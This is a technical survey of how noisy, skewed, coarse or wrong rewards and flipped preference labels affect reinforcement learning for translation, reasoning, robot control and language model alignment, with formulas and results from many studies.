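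The first of these conditions fails when the result of an action depends on chance. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyse which changes to a reward leave which decisions unchanged. Knowing only how outcomes rank is not enough to find the best policy in a random environment. A classic result from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory is that a distorted score preserves all preferences between gambles only if it is a positive multiple of the original plus a constant, so raising scores to a power or taking their roots can change which gamble is preferred.

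With a KL penalty, the distances between scores matter even when each output has a fixed score, because the trained policy weights every output by exp(reward/β). In the earlier example with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, equal starting probabilities and β = 0.3, training on the correct scores gives an average gold score of 0.67. Training on their fourth powers gives 0.64. Training on their squares gives 0.68, but it moves the policy further from its starting point than training on the correct scores does. The trade-off between gold score and KL is therefore still worse at the developer's chosen β.

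All three policies beat the starting average of 0.50. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that training on any reward that preserves the order of outputs improves on the starting policy, as measured by the true reward, when training reaches the optimum of the penalised objective. Training shifts probability from worse outputs to better ones because exp(reward/β) is larger for better outputs. The proof does not establish how much of the possible gain is retained.

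A single network that handles many prompts may also be unable to produce the best output for all of them. It then has to trade improvements on some prompts against improvements on others, and skew changes how much reward each improvement adds. With ρ = 4, raising a translation's score from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 26 times as much reward as raising one from 0.2 to 0.3. This may be why the harshest rater hurt the Chinese system most, since that system's translations started with lower scores.

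Weak signals could also have contributed. Near the Chinese system's average score, raising scores to the fourth power shrinks small differences to about a seventh of their size. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that policy-gradient training is slow when rewards barely vary across a policy's outputs, even if the rewards rank those outputs accurately. The translation systems used Adam, an optimiser that rescales its updates, so training should have compensated for uniform shrinkage but not for uneven shrinkage.

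### Choosing among translation systems

Naradowsky, Zhang and Duh (2020), in *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback*, applied the same three distortions to a different problem and found skew the most harmful. Their learner chose one of eight fixed German–English translation systems for each incoming sentence, and a simulated user rated the translation. Some systems were trained on general text, and others specialised in TED talks or patents.

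The study compared three learners. Epsilon-greedy usually chooses the system with the highest average rating and otherwise picks at random. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to the average of any system it has rarely tried. LinUCB works similarly but predicts ratings from features of the sentence, so it can send patents to one system and talks to another. The table gives the BLEU scores of the chosen translations on a mixture of the three kinds of text.

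| Learner | Undistorted | Variance | Five steps | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 35.0 | 37.5 | 37.3 | 33.1 |
| UCB | 50.1 | 50.7 | 50.2 | 51.0 |
| LinUCB | 48.9 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 45.2 |

Variance is nearly harmless here because the learner has only eight options and thousands of sentences, so it can collect many ratings of each option and average them. A system learning to translate has far more options. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that a twenty-word sentence has about 10^94 possible outputs, and their learner received a rating for one of them.

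Skew can also more easily mislead a learner that selects systems. A system's score varies from sentence to sentence, and a learner that ignores the sentence can only compare averages, as with policies A and B. The general neural system scored 29 BLEU on general text, 34 on talks and 36 on patents, while one patent specialist scored 8, 10 and 62. If every sentence received its system's score for that kind of text and the three kinds were equally common, the general system would have the higher average, 0.33 to 0.27 on a 0-to-1 scale. If a harsh rater reported the fourth power of each score, the specialist would have the higher average, 0.050 to 0.013.

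The direction of the skew in the 2020 study is unclear, however. Naradowsky and colleagues describe a harsher critic with a skew of 0.25, but in the 2017 formula an exponent of 0.25 makes a rater very lenient, raising a score of 0.3 to 0.74. If they used that formula, they simulated the opposite of what they describe. With a lenient rater, the general system would stay ahead of the patent specialist in the example above, by 0.76 to 0.66.

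The evidence that skew does harm is also weak. UCB did slightly better with skewed ratings than with undistorted ones. Epsilon-greedy lost 1.9 points to skew, but it gained more than 2 points from variance and from coarse ratings. Neither of those should help, so differences of this size may be chance. Only LinUCB's loss of 3.7 points stands out. LinUCB assumes a linear relation between the features and the ratings, and skew may make that relation nonlinear.

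The mix of sentences affected scores much more than the style of rating did. UCB with the same five-step ratings scored 33.8 instead of 50.2 in another of the study's tests, which used shuffled text from the same three sources. The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Variance matters when a learner has few ratings per option, and skew matters when it compares averages over varied outcomes, but the 2020 numbers are too erratic to show how much.

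### How many steps a scale needs

Coarseness can mislead a learner in the same way as skew. Suppose raters give a thumbs up to anything scoring 0.5 or more. If policy A always earns a thumbs up and policy B earns one only half the time, training favours A, the better policy. If the raters raise the threshold to 0.6 and A never earns a thumbs up, training favours B. Training on binary ratings maximises the chance of reaching the threshold, which may or may not also maximise the average score.

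*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares continuous and pass/fail scores on a task where a model draws a box around an object in a photograph. The continuous score is the area shared by the drawn box and the correct box, divided by the total area they cover. The pass/fail scores apply a threshold of 0.5 or 0.75 to that value. All the models drew boxes that scored above 0.5 about 78% of the time. At stricter thresholds, the models trained on pass/fail scores did worse than those trained on the continuous score, and sampling more outputs during training did not help them catch up. The models trained on the continuous score also used a different training method, so the gap may not be due to the scores alone.

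Human thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings lose less information than a perfectly consistent cut-off would, because averaging enough ratings from inconsistent raters recovers the order of the outputs. The number of ratings needed depends on how close the outputs are to the cut-off. Suppose raters' impressions of each output have a standard deviation of 0.2, and they give a thumbs-up when their impression is above 0.5. Separating two outputs with mean impressions of 0.5 and 0.6 by two standard errors takes about 50 ratings per output. Separating outputs at 0.8 and 0.9 takes about 175. On a fine scale without cut-offs, either pair would take 32.

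Noise added after rounding contains no such information, but it can still help training. Many recent methods sample a group of outputs for one prompt and compare each score with the group's average. On a coarse scale, the whole group often ties, and the update is then zero. In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the rewards of language models scored on fixed criteria, such as a correct answer. On average, training with noise matched the ordinary method's performance in about a tenth of the steps, and ended 4% higher after a similar number of steps. The noise can't show which of two tied outputs is better, and its average effect on a tied group is zero. The researchers suggest it helps by encouraging exploration and steadying the updates.

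Recent experiments with other automatic rewards also indicate that a scale with many levels is often unnecessary. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* compared rewards with two, four, six and eight levels for a model that locates items on a computer screen.

The average results in that 2025 paper did not differ meaningfully (65.1, 65.2, 65.2 and 64.8). In *CoRPO* (2025), a scale with only four values (−2, −1, 1 and 2) worked much better than whole numbers from 0 to 10. The average score over sixteen attempts at familiar kinds of task rose from 0.37 to 0.56, although the share of tasks with at least one success fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83. The four-value scale has fewer steps, but it also emphasizes the difference between bad and good outputs, because the gap between −1 and 1 is twice as wide as the other gaps.

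Fine distinctions between scores can even do harm when they mostly reflect error. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) tests a method that estimates how uncertain a reward model is about its scores and groups the responses that the model can't reliably tell apart. In a simulation, the reward combined instruction following with an irrelevant preference for a certain style. Training on the raw reward produced a policy that overdid the style and followed instructions less well, while training on the grouped scores preserved instruction following. In tests of instruction following and mathematics with popular reward models, grouping was never significantly worse than using the raw scores and was often much better. Grouping also discards some real differences in quality, so it helps only where small gaps in the score are unreliable.

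### Errors the simulations leave out

Both translation studies compute each simulated rating from the gold score alone, so two translations with the same gold score get the same rating on average. Real rating errors can also depend on the sentence and its translation. Ratings may be noisier for some sentences than for others, which slows learning but doesn't change its direction. Raters may also be too generous to some translations, such as those that read smoothly but get the meaning wrong, which changes what the policy learns.

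The simulations also leave out errors that raters share, because the 2017 noise model measures only how far people depart from the average rating. Fitting it to 7,200 human-rated sentences makes the amount of scatter more realistic, but can't show whether the ratings centre on the right score.

A test with real users gave a much worse result than the simulations. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used star ratings of 69,412 product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. Half of the titles averaged five stars, so their ratings gave little information for telling them apart. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05). The annotators also agreed poorly with each other, so the users' ratings may not be the only reason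 for the lack of correlation. The researchers suspect that users were also rating the product, its picture or their satisfaction with the purchase.

Training directly on the star ratings gave a BLEU score of 28.2, compared with 28.4 for the starting system. Shuffling the ratings among the translations before training gave the same 28.2. A second method, which used a model of the ratings to score new translations, raised the predicted user rating by 1.5 points without improving BLEU. The ratings model greatly overestimated the quality of translations with major faults.

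The comparison with the simulations isn't exact. The eBay system learned from stored ratings of an older system's translations, with only one translation per title, whereas Nguyen and colleagues collected a new score for each new output. These limits may explain some of the failure. But if the ratings had been coarse and noisy yet still centred on quality, the system should have learned more from them than it did from shuffled ratings.

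## Wrong answer labels in reinforcement learning for reasoning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each output and usually gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with a reference answer. For code, it runs the output against a set of tests.

People still write many of the reference answers and tests, and their mistakes lead to wrong rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and cites a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of coding problems, are wrong. The checking programs also make errors. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the reference answer only in language, formatting or notation.

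### Scoring answers as a group

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy produces a group of answers to the same question, often 16, and the program gives each one a reward. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the group has four answers and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the rewards are tied and every advantage is zero. GRPO also clips its updates, so once the probability of a word has moved by more than about a fifth, further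 reward for moving it the same way has no effect.

### Inverted groups and single flips

Suppose an error inverts all the rewards in a group, so that 1, 0, 0, 0 becomes 0, 1, 1, 1. The mean changes from 0.25 to 0.75 and the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

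where A is the advantage without errors. At p = 0.2 the expected advantage is 60% of the clean one, and at p = 0.4 it is 20%. It still points the right way for any p below one half. At one half it vanishes, and above that the policy learns to give wrong answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, derive this result and show that the expected policy gradient shrinks by the same factor as long as clipping has no effect.

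Individual updates, however, stay the same size, and at p = 0.4 two in five of them point the wrong way. If a single group only weakly indicates the right direction even without errors, the learner needs about 1/0.2² = 25 times as many groups for an equally reliable average.

Errors can also hit answers one at a time. Suppose the checker accepts a share a of the wrong answers and rejects a share b of the right ones. The average reward is then a for a wrong answer and 1 − b for a right one, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to

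J = 1 − a − b

If both shares equal p, J is 1 − 2p, the same factor as for inverted groups. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the recorded rewards, which flipping individual labels can change. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is J divided by this standard deviation.

The division matters most when nearly all the answers in a group are right. In a group of sixteen answers with fifteen right, inverting all the labels together 10% of the time leaves 80% of the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers. Flipping each label separately 10% of the time leaves only 59%, because the flips usually increase the spread of the rewards.

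If all sixteen answers are right, flipping all their labels together gives sixteen zeros and no update. Flipping labels independently creates a false contrast between the answers 81% of the time. If only one label is flipped, that answer gets an advantage of −3.9 although it is as good as the others. These false contrasts cancel on average because every answer is equally likely to have its label flipped, but they make the updates noisier.

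Plesner and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on a coding task, using Qwen3 8B as the policy and an error rate of 10%. The best score was 0.900 without errors, 0.891 with inverted groups and 0.864 with separate flips. A second policy, GLM4 9B, showed a similar difference, but most comparisons rest on one or two training runs.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. They conclude that errors with a positive J change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Real training stops before the policy gets there, though. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' runs with J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were rejections of right answers and 14.6% when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8% without errors.

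### Learning from wrong and random rewards

Two 2025 studies reported that policies could learn from very inaccurate rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and inverted the rewards for randomly chosen questions. With 40% of questions inverted, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were inverted. At 50%, training collapsed, as the (1 − 2p) rule predicts.

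The size of that rise is misleading. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the same model at 41.6% before training, using a different prompt, so much of the improvement from 5% probably came from learning to finish an answer and present it in the expected form. Robustness also depended on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues inverted 30% of its questions.

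Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for whole questions because they expected flipping single answers to do little except slow learning. Later coding results suggest the opposite for GRPO. These results do not strictly contradict that expectation, because Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older method that uses a trained critic's predictions instead of the group's mean and standard deviation.

Shao and colleagues went further and removed the correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO and five kinds of reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

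| An answer earns a reward of 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| It matches the correct answer | 29.1 |
| It matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a supposedly wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

The wrong labels were the model's most common answers to the training questions, and only questions where that answer did not match the reference answer were kept. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with wrong or random rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the substitutes for correct answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to 4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended.

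Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about which answers are right, so any gain must come from something else. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote Python code in its reasoning, which it could not run. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more, even with random rewards.

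In its conference abstract, *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, which can favour habits the model already has. If clipping takes effect once a word's probability has risen by a fifth, a word that starts at 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. Above that, a high random reward no longer pushes the probability up, but a low one still pushes it down. A word that starts at 0.9 can't reach the limit, because a rise of a fifth would take its probability above 1. Random rewards can therefore shift probability towards what was already likely.

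Other researchers dispute how much clipping explains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives contamination as the cause, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report the evidence for this. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model did so for 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the Qwen model improved steadily only with correct rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave models random strings of text and random rewards, and the outcome depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

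These explanations can all be partly right. In each, the gain from random rewards depends on what the model could already do, so the gain is poor evidence that training tolerates wrong labels.

### How wrong were the wrong labels?

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly wrong labels from *Spurious Rewards* by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the reference gave only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer written in another form.

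They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, and a second model to catch equivalent answers that the checking program missed. In the final round they inspected 100 of the remaining labels by hand and found no errors. The process removed the 16.4% of labels that were right or possibly right, and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on this cleaned set of wrong labels than when trained on correct labels, 10.0 points lower on the AIME competitions and 8.5 points lower on the AMC competitions. In the original experiment, the gap on MATH-500 was only 5 points. The average loss grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

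The policy trained entirely on wrong labels still solved more problems on its first attempt than the starting model, so Zhu and Kang go too far in calling the earlier findings invalid. But it did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting an answer in the box, so the wrong labels probably added nothing beyond practice with the format. With several attempts at each problem, the policy trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the starting model, by up to 6.1 points.

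Wrong labels of this kind are easy for the policy to learn because they are mistakes it already tends to make. It received 149% more reward when trained on them than when trained on correct labels. Random numbers between 1 and 1,000 were even worse labels, leaving the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model. An answer almost never matches a random number, so most groups provide no training signal. But a single lucky match in a group of sixteen has an advantage of 3.9, which strongly reinforces whatever reasoning led to it.

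### Redrawn and persistent errors

Plesner and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each and rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. To simulate errors, they inverted all the test results for a group with probability p. They scored the policy on 90 other problems using correct test results. The table gives the average of two evaluations late in training.

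| Chance of inversion (p) | Expected advantage, relative to clean | Score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to 1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to 1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to 0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 | −53.5 (runs varied widely) |

Losses stayed within about 1 point with up to 20% inversions and reached 2 points at 30%. The intervals are wide, and at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of nearly 3 points. The intervals also reflect only differences between training runs, not the choice of the 90 problems. Part of the robustness may come from a penalty for outputs without a code block, which the researchers never inverted. The starting model scored only 0.487, partly because it often ran out of space before finishing, so some of the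 gain again comes from format.

The main difference from Zhu and Kang's experiment is how long an error lasts. Plesner and colleagues decided separately, each time a problem came up, whether to invert its rewards. With 48 problems per step and about 260 steps, each problem came up roughly 33 times. At p = 0.2, the rewards were right about 27 times and inverted about 7 times, so correct answers were still rewarded more often than wrong ones on every problem. A wrong reference answer is wrong all 33 times, so the policy never gets a correct reward for that problem and more training reinforces the mistake.

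Lv and colleagues' result does not test persistence either. Accuracy levelled off within the first 150 steps, which at 128 questions per step covers 19,200 questions from a set of 57,000. Few questions can have come up twice by then, so the policy had little chance to learn a particular wrong answer by repetition.

The two kinds of error also reward different answers. Suppose the right answer is 12 and the policy's usual mistake is 15. Inverting the rewards favours every answer except 12, and the answers rewarded this way have little in common across many questions. A reference answer of 15 rewards only 15, so it strengthens one particular mistake and the reasoning behind it. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the studies mainly by distinguishing random flips from labels that follow the model's own errors.

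For the same reason, error rates from the two kinds of experiment are not comparable. If a share w of the reference answers is wrong and a wrong answer matches a wrong reference with probability m, the average reward over all questions is 1 − w for right answers and w·m for wrong ones. With w = 0.5 and m = 0.3, right answers keep an advantage of 0.35 in average reward. Inverting the rewards in half of the groups removes this advantage entirely. This may be why Zhu and Kang's policies trained with half of the labels wrong finished only 3.1 to 7.3 points below those trained on clean labels, while inverting half of the rewards ruined the coding policy. General habits such as checking a calculation still increase reward on the correctly labelled questions.

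Persistent errors are not always harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of the same set of Python problems, in which some tests let wrong programs pass. These tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems.

### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang also tested real human errors. BIRD is a dataset of questions about databases, each paired with a reference query that people wrote in the database language SQL. Questions in ordinary language are often ambiguous, and a query can run without answering the question. In a random sample of 600 items, one researcher proposed corrections and another checked each one. They corrected 372 items, or 62%.

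They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on both versions of the sample, with ten passes through the data. They tested the models on separate questions whose reference queries had also been checked and corrected. The models trained on the original items were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

This is stronger evidence about human error than either kind of simulation, because nobody had to guess which mistakes people make or how often. But it covers only one dataset, which has an unusually high error rate. Ten passes through a small sample also give a policy more opportunity to learn individual mistakes than one pass through a large one.

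### Why correcting the rewards did little

If the error rates are known, a learner can adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each recorded reward with

corrected reward = (recorded reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

where a is again the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and b the share of right answers that it rejects. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a recorded 1 becomes 1.29 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.14. A right answer then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.

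The correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO. It shifts every reward by the same amount and scales all differences equally, and GRPO removes both changes when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore change the division step. One version omits it, and the other divides by an estimate of the spread that the rewards would have without errors, found by subtracting the variance due to flips.

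The version without division multiplies every advantage by 1/J. If all questions share the same error rates, this only strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty and doesn't change which answers the updates favour. The stronger reward helps because flips weaken the reward but not the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, flips lower the accuracy at which GRPO settles. Rad and colleagues' conclusion that errors affect only the speed of learning holds without such a penalty.

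On school mathematics problems with simulated flips (a = 0.2, b = 0.3), the correction raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 65.9% to 70.6%, compared with 74.3% after training without flips. A small Llama model rose from 53.0% to 68.5%, above the 65.7% it reached without flips. The correction only restores the clean average, so it should not outperform clean training, and part of the Llama model's gain may be chance. With real reward models, whose error rates were estimated from examples with known answers, the gains were up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 points in coding.

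Zhu and Kang tested a related correction on wrong reference answers and gave it the true error rates. It brought no consistent gain when half of the mathematics labels were wrong. On the database questions, policies trained with the correction were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than policies trained on corrected items, and no better overall than policies trained without any correction.

A correction based on a single pair of error rates can't fix wrong reference answers, because those rates describe the whole dataset and not any one question. If the right answer to a question is 12 but the reference answer is 15, then 12 always gets a recorded reward of 0 and 15 always gets 1, and 15 still has the higher reward after the correction. Correctly labelled questions needed no correction. Fixing this would require knowing which questions have wrong labels, and someone who knew that could correct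 or remove them. In Gupta and Joshi's review, rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong reference answers.

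## Comparisons with randomly flipped labels

A comparison can be wrong only if the wrong output is recorded as the winner, so most experiments on bad comparisons reverse a random share of the labels. These flips weaken what a reward model learns, but they don't change which output it scores higher as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels for every kind of comparison. When labels are limited, the weakening alone can do serious harm.

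### How flips shrink the learned gap

Suppose raters prefer output y₁ to output y₂ with probability q, and an accident such as a misclick then reverses each recorded choice with probability ε. The record names y₁ as the winner in this share of comparisons:

observed share = (1 − ε)·q + ε·(1 − q) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·q

Subtracting one half from both sides shows that the winner's lead over an even split shrinks from q − ½ to (1 − 2ε)(q − ½). For any ε below one half, the same output still wins most comparisons, but by a smaller margin. With q = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the observed share is 0.68. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a share of q corresponds to a score gap of log[q/(1 − q)], so the learned gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

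| Flip rate | Observed share (q = 0.8) | Learned gap | Labels needed for a close pair, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.49 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

Random flips shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, like a skewed scale that compresses the largest differences. At a flip rate of 20%, a very small gap keeps 60% of its size, while a gap of 2.94 (q = 0.95) keeps only 41%. No gap can exceed 1.39 after flipping, because even an output that everyone prefers loses one comparison in five.

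A smaller gap has the same effect on the policy as a larger β, because the trained policy depends on reward/β. In the earlier example with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and β = 0.3, flipping 20% of the labels changes the trained policy's probabilities from 9%, 24% and 67% to about 16%, 30% and 54%. Lowering β to 0.18 would restore the original policy. The same holds for DPO. But this remedy requires many labels, because a lower β also amplifies the random error in each estimated gap.

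The last column of the table follows from the size of that random error. For a close pair, each label is nearly a coin toss with or without flips, so flips hardly change the random error in the observed share, but they multiply the lead by 1 − 2ε. Random error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², as it did for inverted groups of rewards. For lopsided pairs the multiple is higher, but very few labels are needed without flips. With q = 0.95, flipping 20% of labels raises the number needed to identify the winner by two standard errors from about one to about ten.

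Careless answers do half as much damage as reversed ones, because a rater who picks a side without reading is right half of the time if the interface assigns the sides at random. If 40% of the answers in a dataset are careless, they flip 20% of its labels.

### Simulated teachers for robots and games

Early experiments with video games fit this arithmetic fairly well. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the Atari study behind the modern form of RLHF, on most games human labels worked as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of labels computed from the game's true reward. Their results often matched those from 40% fewer computed labels. By the formula, a flip rate of about 11% would waste 40% of the labels.

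*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports mistake rates of 5% to 10% in its human labels. Simulated mistakes at those rates had little effect in most games but considerably hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes probably don't explain all of the 2017 gap, since the researchers also suspected inconsistency between raters and an uneven pace of labelling.

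*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a set of simulated teachers for testing how different faults in feedback affect robot-control learners. Each teacher uses the task's true reward to compare two short clips of a simulated robot.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Random | Follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs most often on close pairs |
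| Mistaken | Answers perfectly, then reverses 10% of its answers |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it |
| Skipping | Gives no answer when both clips are poor |
| Indifferent | Declares a tie when the totals are close |

The tasks were making a two-legged robot walk, making a four-legged robot walk, pressing a button, and sweeping an object to a target. The two learners, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, alternate between fitting a reward model to the labels and training a policy on it. PEBBLE also rescores its past experience whenever the reward model changes. Each combination of learner, teacher and task had ten runs.

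Both learners did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and indifferent teachers, but often did poorly with the random and mistaken ones. A 10% flip rate was enough to hurt performance, although by the formula it is equivalent to losing just 36% of the labels. The extra harm may arise because the walking tasks used at most 2,000 labels, so a neural network can memorise individual mistakes. It may also arise because the clips come from the learner's own behaviour, so an early error in the reward model affects what the robot tries next and which clips the teacher compares.

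Other control experiments also found large losses. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), raising the error rate from 0 to 20% reduced some learners' performance by up to 73% on particular datasets. That is a worst case, from a paper that proposes a more robust alternative.

On the four-legged robot, the skipping and indifferent teachers produced better policies than the perfect one. A perfect teacher picks a winner even when two clips are almost equal, and the Bradley–Terry loss then keeps falling as the model moves their scores further apart. A tie trains the model to give the two clips similar scores. This may be why a less decisive teacher helped, although Lee and colleagues did not test the explanation.

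The short-sighted teacher errs systematically rather than at random. It gives more than half of the weight to the last seven steps of a clip, so it consistently prefers a clip that starts badly and ends well to one that does the opposite. Lee and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about the effect of this bias.

### Simulated labels against human ones

Simulated teachers save money, but they are useful only if their labels produce policies similar to those trained on human labels. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared the most common simulated teacher with a crowd of people on three tasks, in which a simulated robot learned to stand, walk and run. They found that the simulated labels were a good substitute in some circumstances, and that the two kinds of label did not have to agree closely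 to produce similar policies.

That result makes sense if many of the disagreements are about clips of nearly equal quality, where either choice has little effect on the learned reward. As with the simulated raters in AlpacaFarm, a simulator's agreement with people is a poor test of the simulator.

Human labels gave better policies early in training, but simulated labels gave better ones by the end, possibly because early clips differ in obvious ways. Once the robot is trained, its clips all look competent, so people find them hard to rank, though a computed reward can still separate them. If so, a constant flip rate is a poor model of human error, since people would make more mistakes as the policy improves.

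Metcalf and colleagues also trained only on comparisons where people strongly agreed. This did not meaningfully improve the policies, just as filtering out inconsistent raters did little to improve translation.

*Uni-RLHF* (2024) supports the use of crowd labels for learning from recorded robot behaviour. Policies trained on crowd labels were competitive with those trained on computed labels in most environments, though each average covers only three runs.

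### Language models trained on flipped comparisons

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) of Google measured how flipped labels affect DPO. They used a policy with 770 million parameters and a gold reward model with 11 billion. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For each prompt, the starting policy wrote eight outputs, which the researchers grouped into four pairs and labelled using the gold model's scores.

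The researchers tested three types of label noise separately. The simplest flipped each label with the same probability. The second sampled the winner using the Bradley–Terry formula, with a temperature that controlled how random the choice was. The third added Gaussian noise to each output's score and picked the output with the higher result, to imitate an inaccurate reward model. The researchers tuned each type to the same overall flip rates, from 5% to 50%, and measured how often the trained policy's output had a higher gold score than the starting policy's.

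Each 10-percentage-point increase in the flip rate lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the flip rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the flip rate was above 40%. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45%, with a win rate above one half, but at 50% the trained policy was worse than the starting one.

The formula for labels helps explain the steepening curve. Flipping 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels makes a dataset about as useful as a correctly labeled one with 64%, 36%, 16% or 4% as many labels. If every halving of the data lowers quality by about the same amount, going from 30% to 40% flips lowers it about three times as much as going from 0 to 10%. At 50% the labels contain no information, so training can only move the policy at random.

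All three types of noise did similar harm at the same overall flip rate. Gao, Alon and Metzler conclude that the harm depends on the rate rather than the type. But in all three types, the better output always has more than an even chance of winning, however close the two outputs are. Their conclusion may not apply to errors that break this condition.

A more recent test found much smaller losses. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets. It flipped up to 40% of the labels and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the policy's response was more helpful than a reference response.

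| Flips added | Win rate, Anthropic HH | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.5% | 60.3% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 55.5% |

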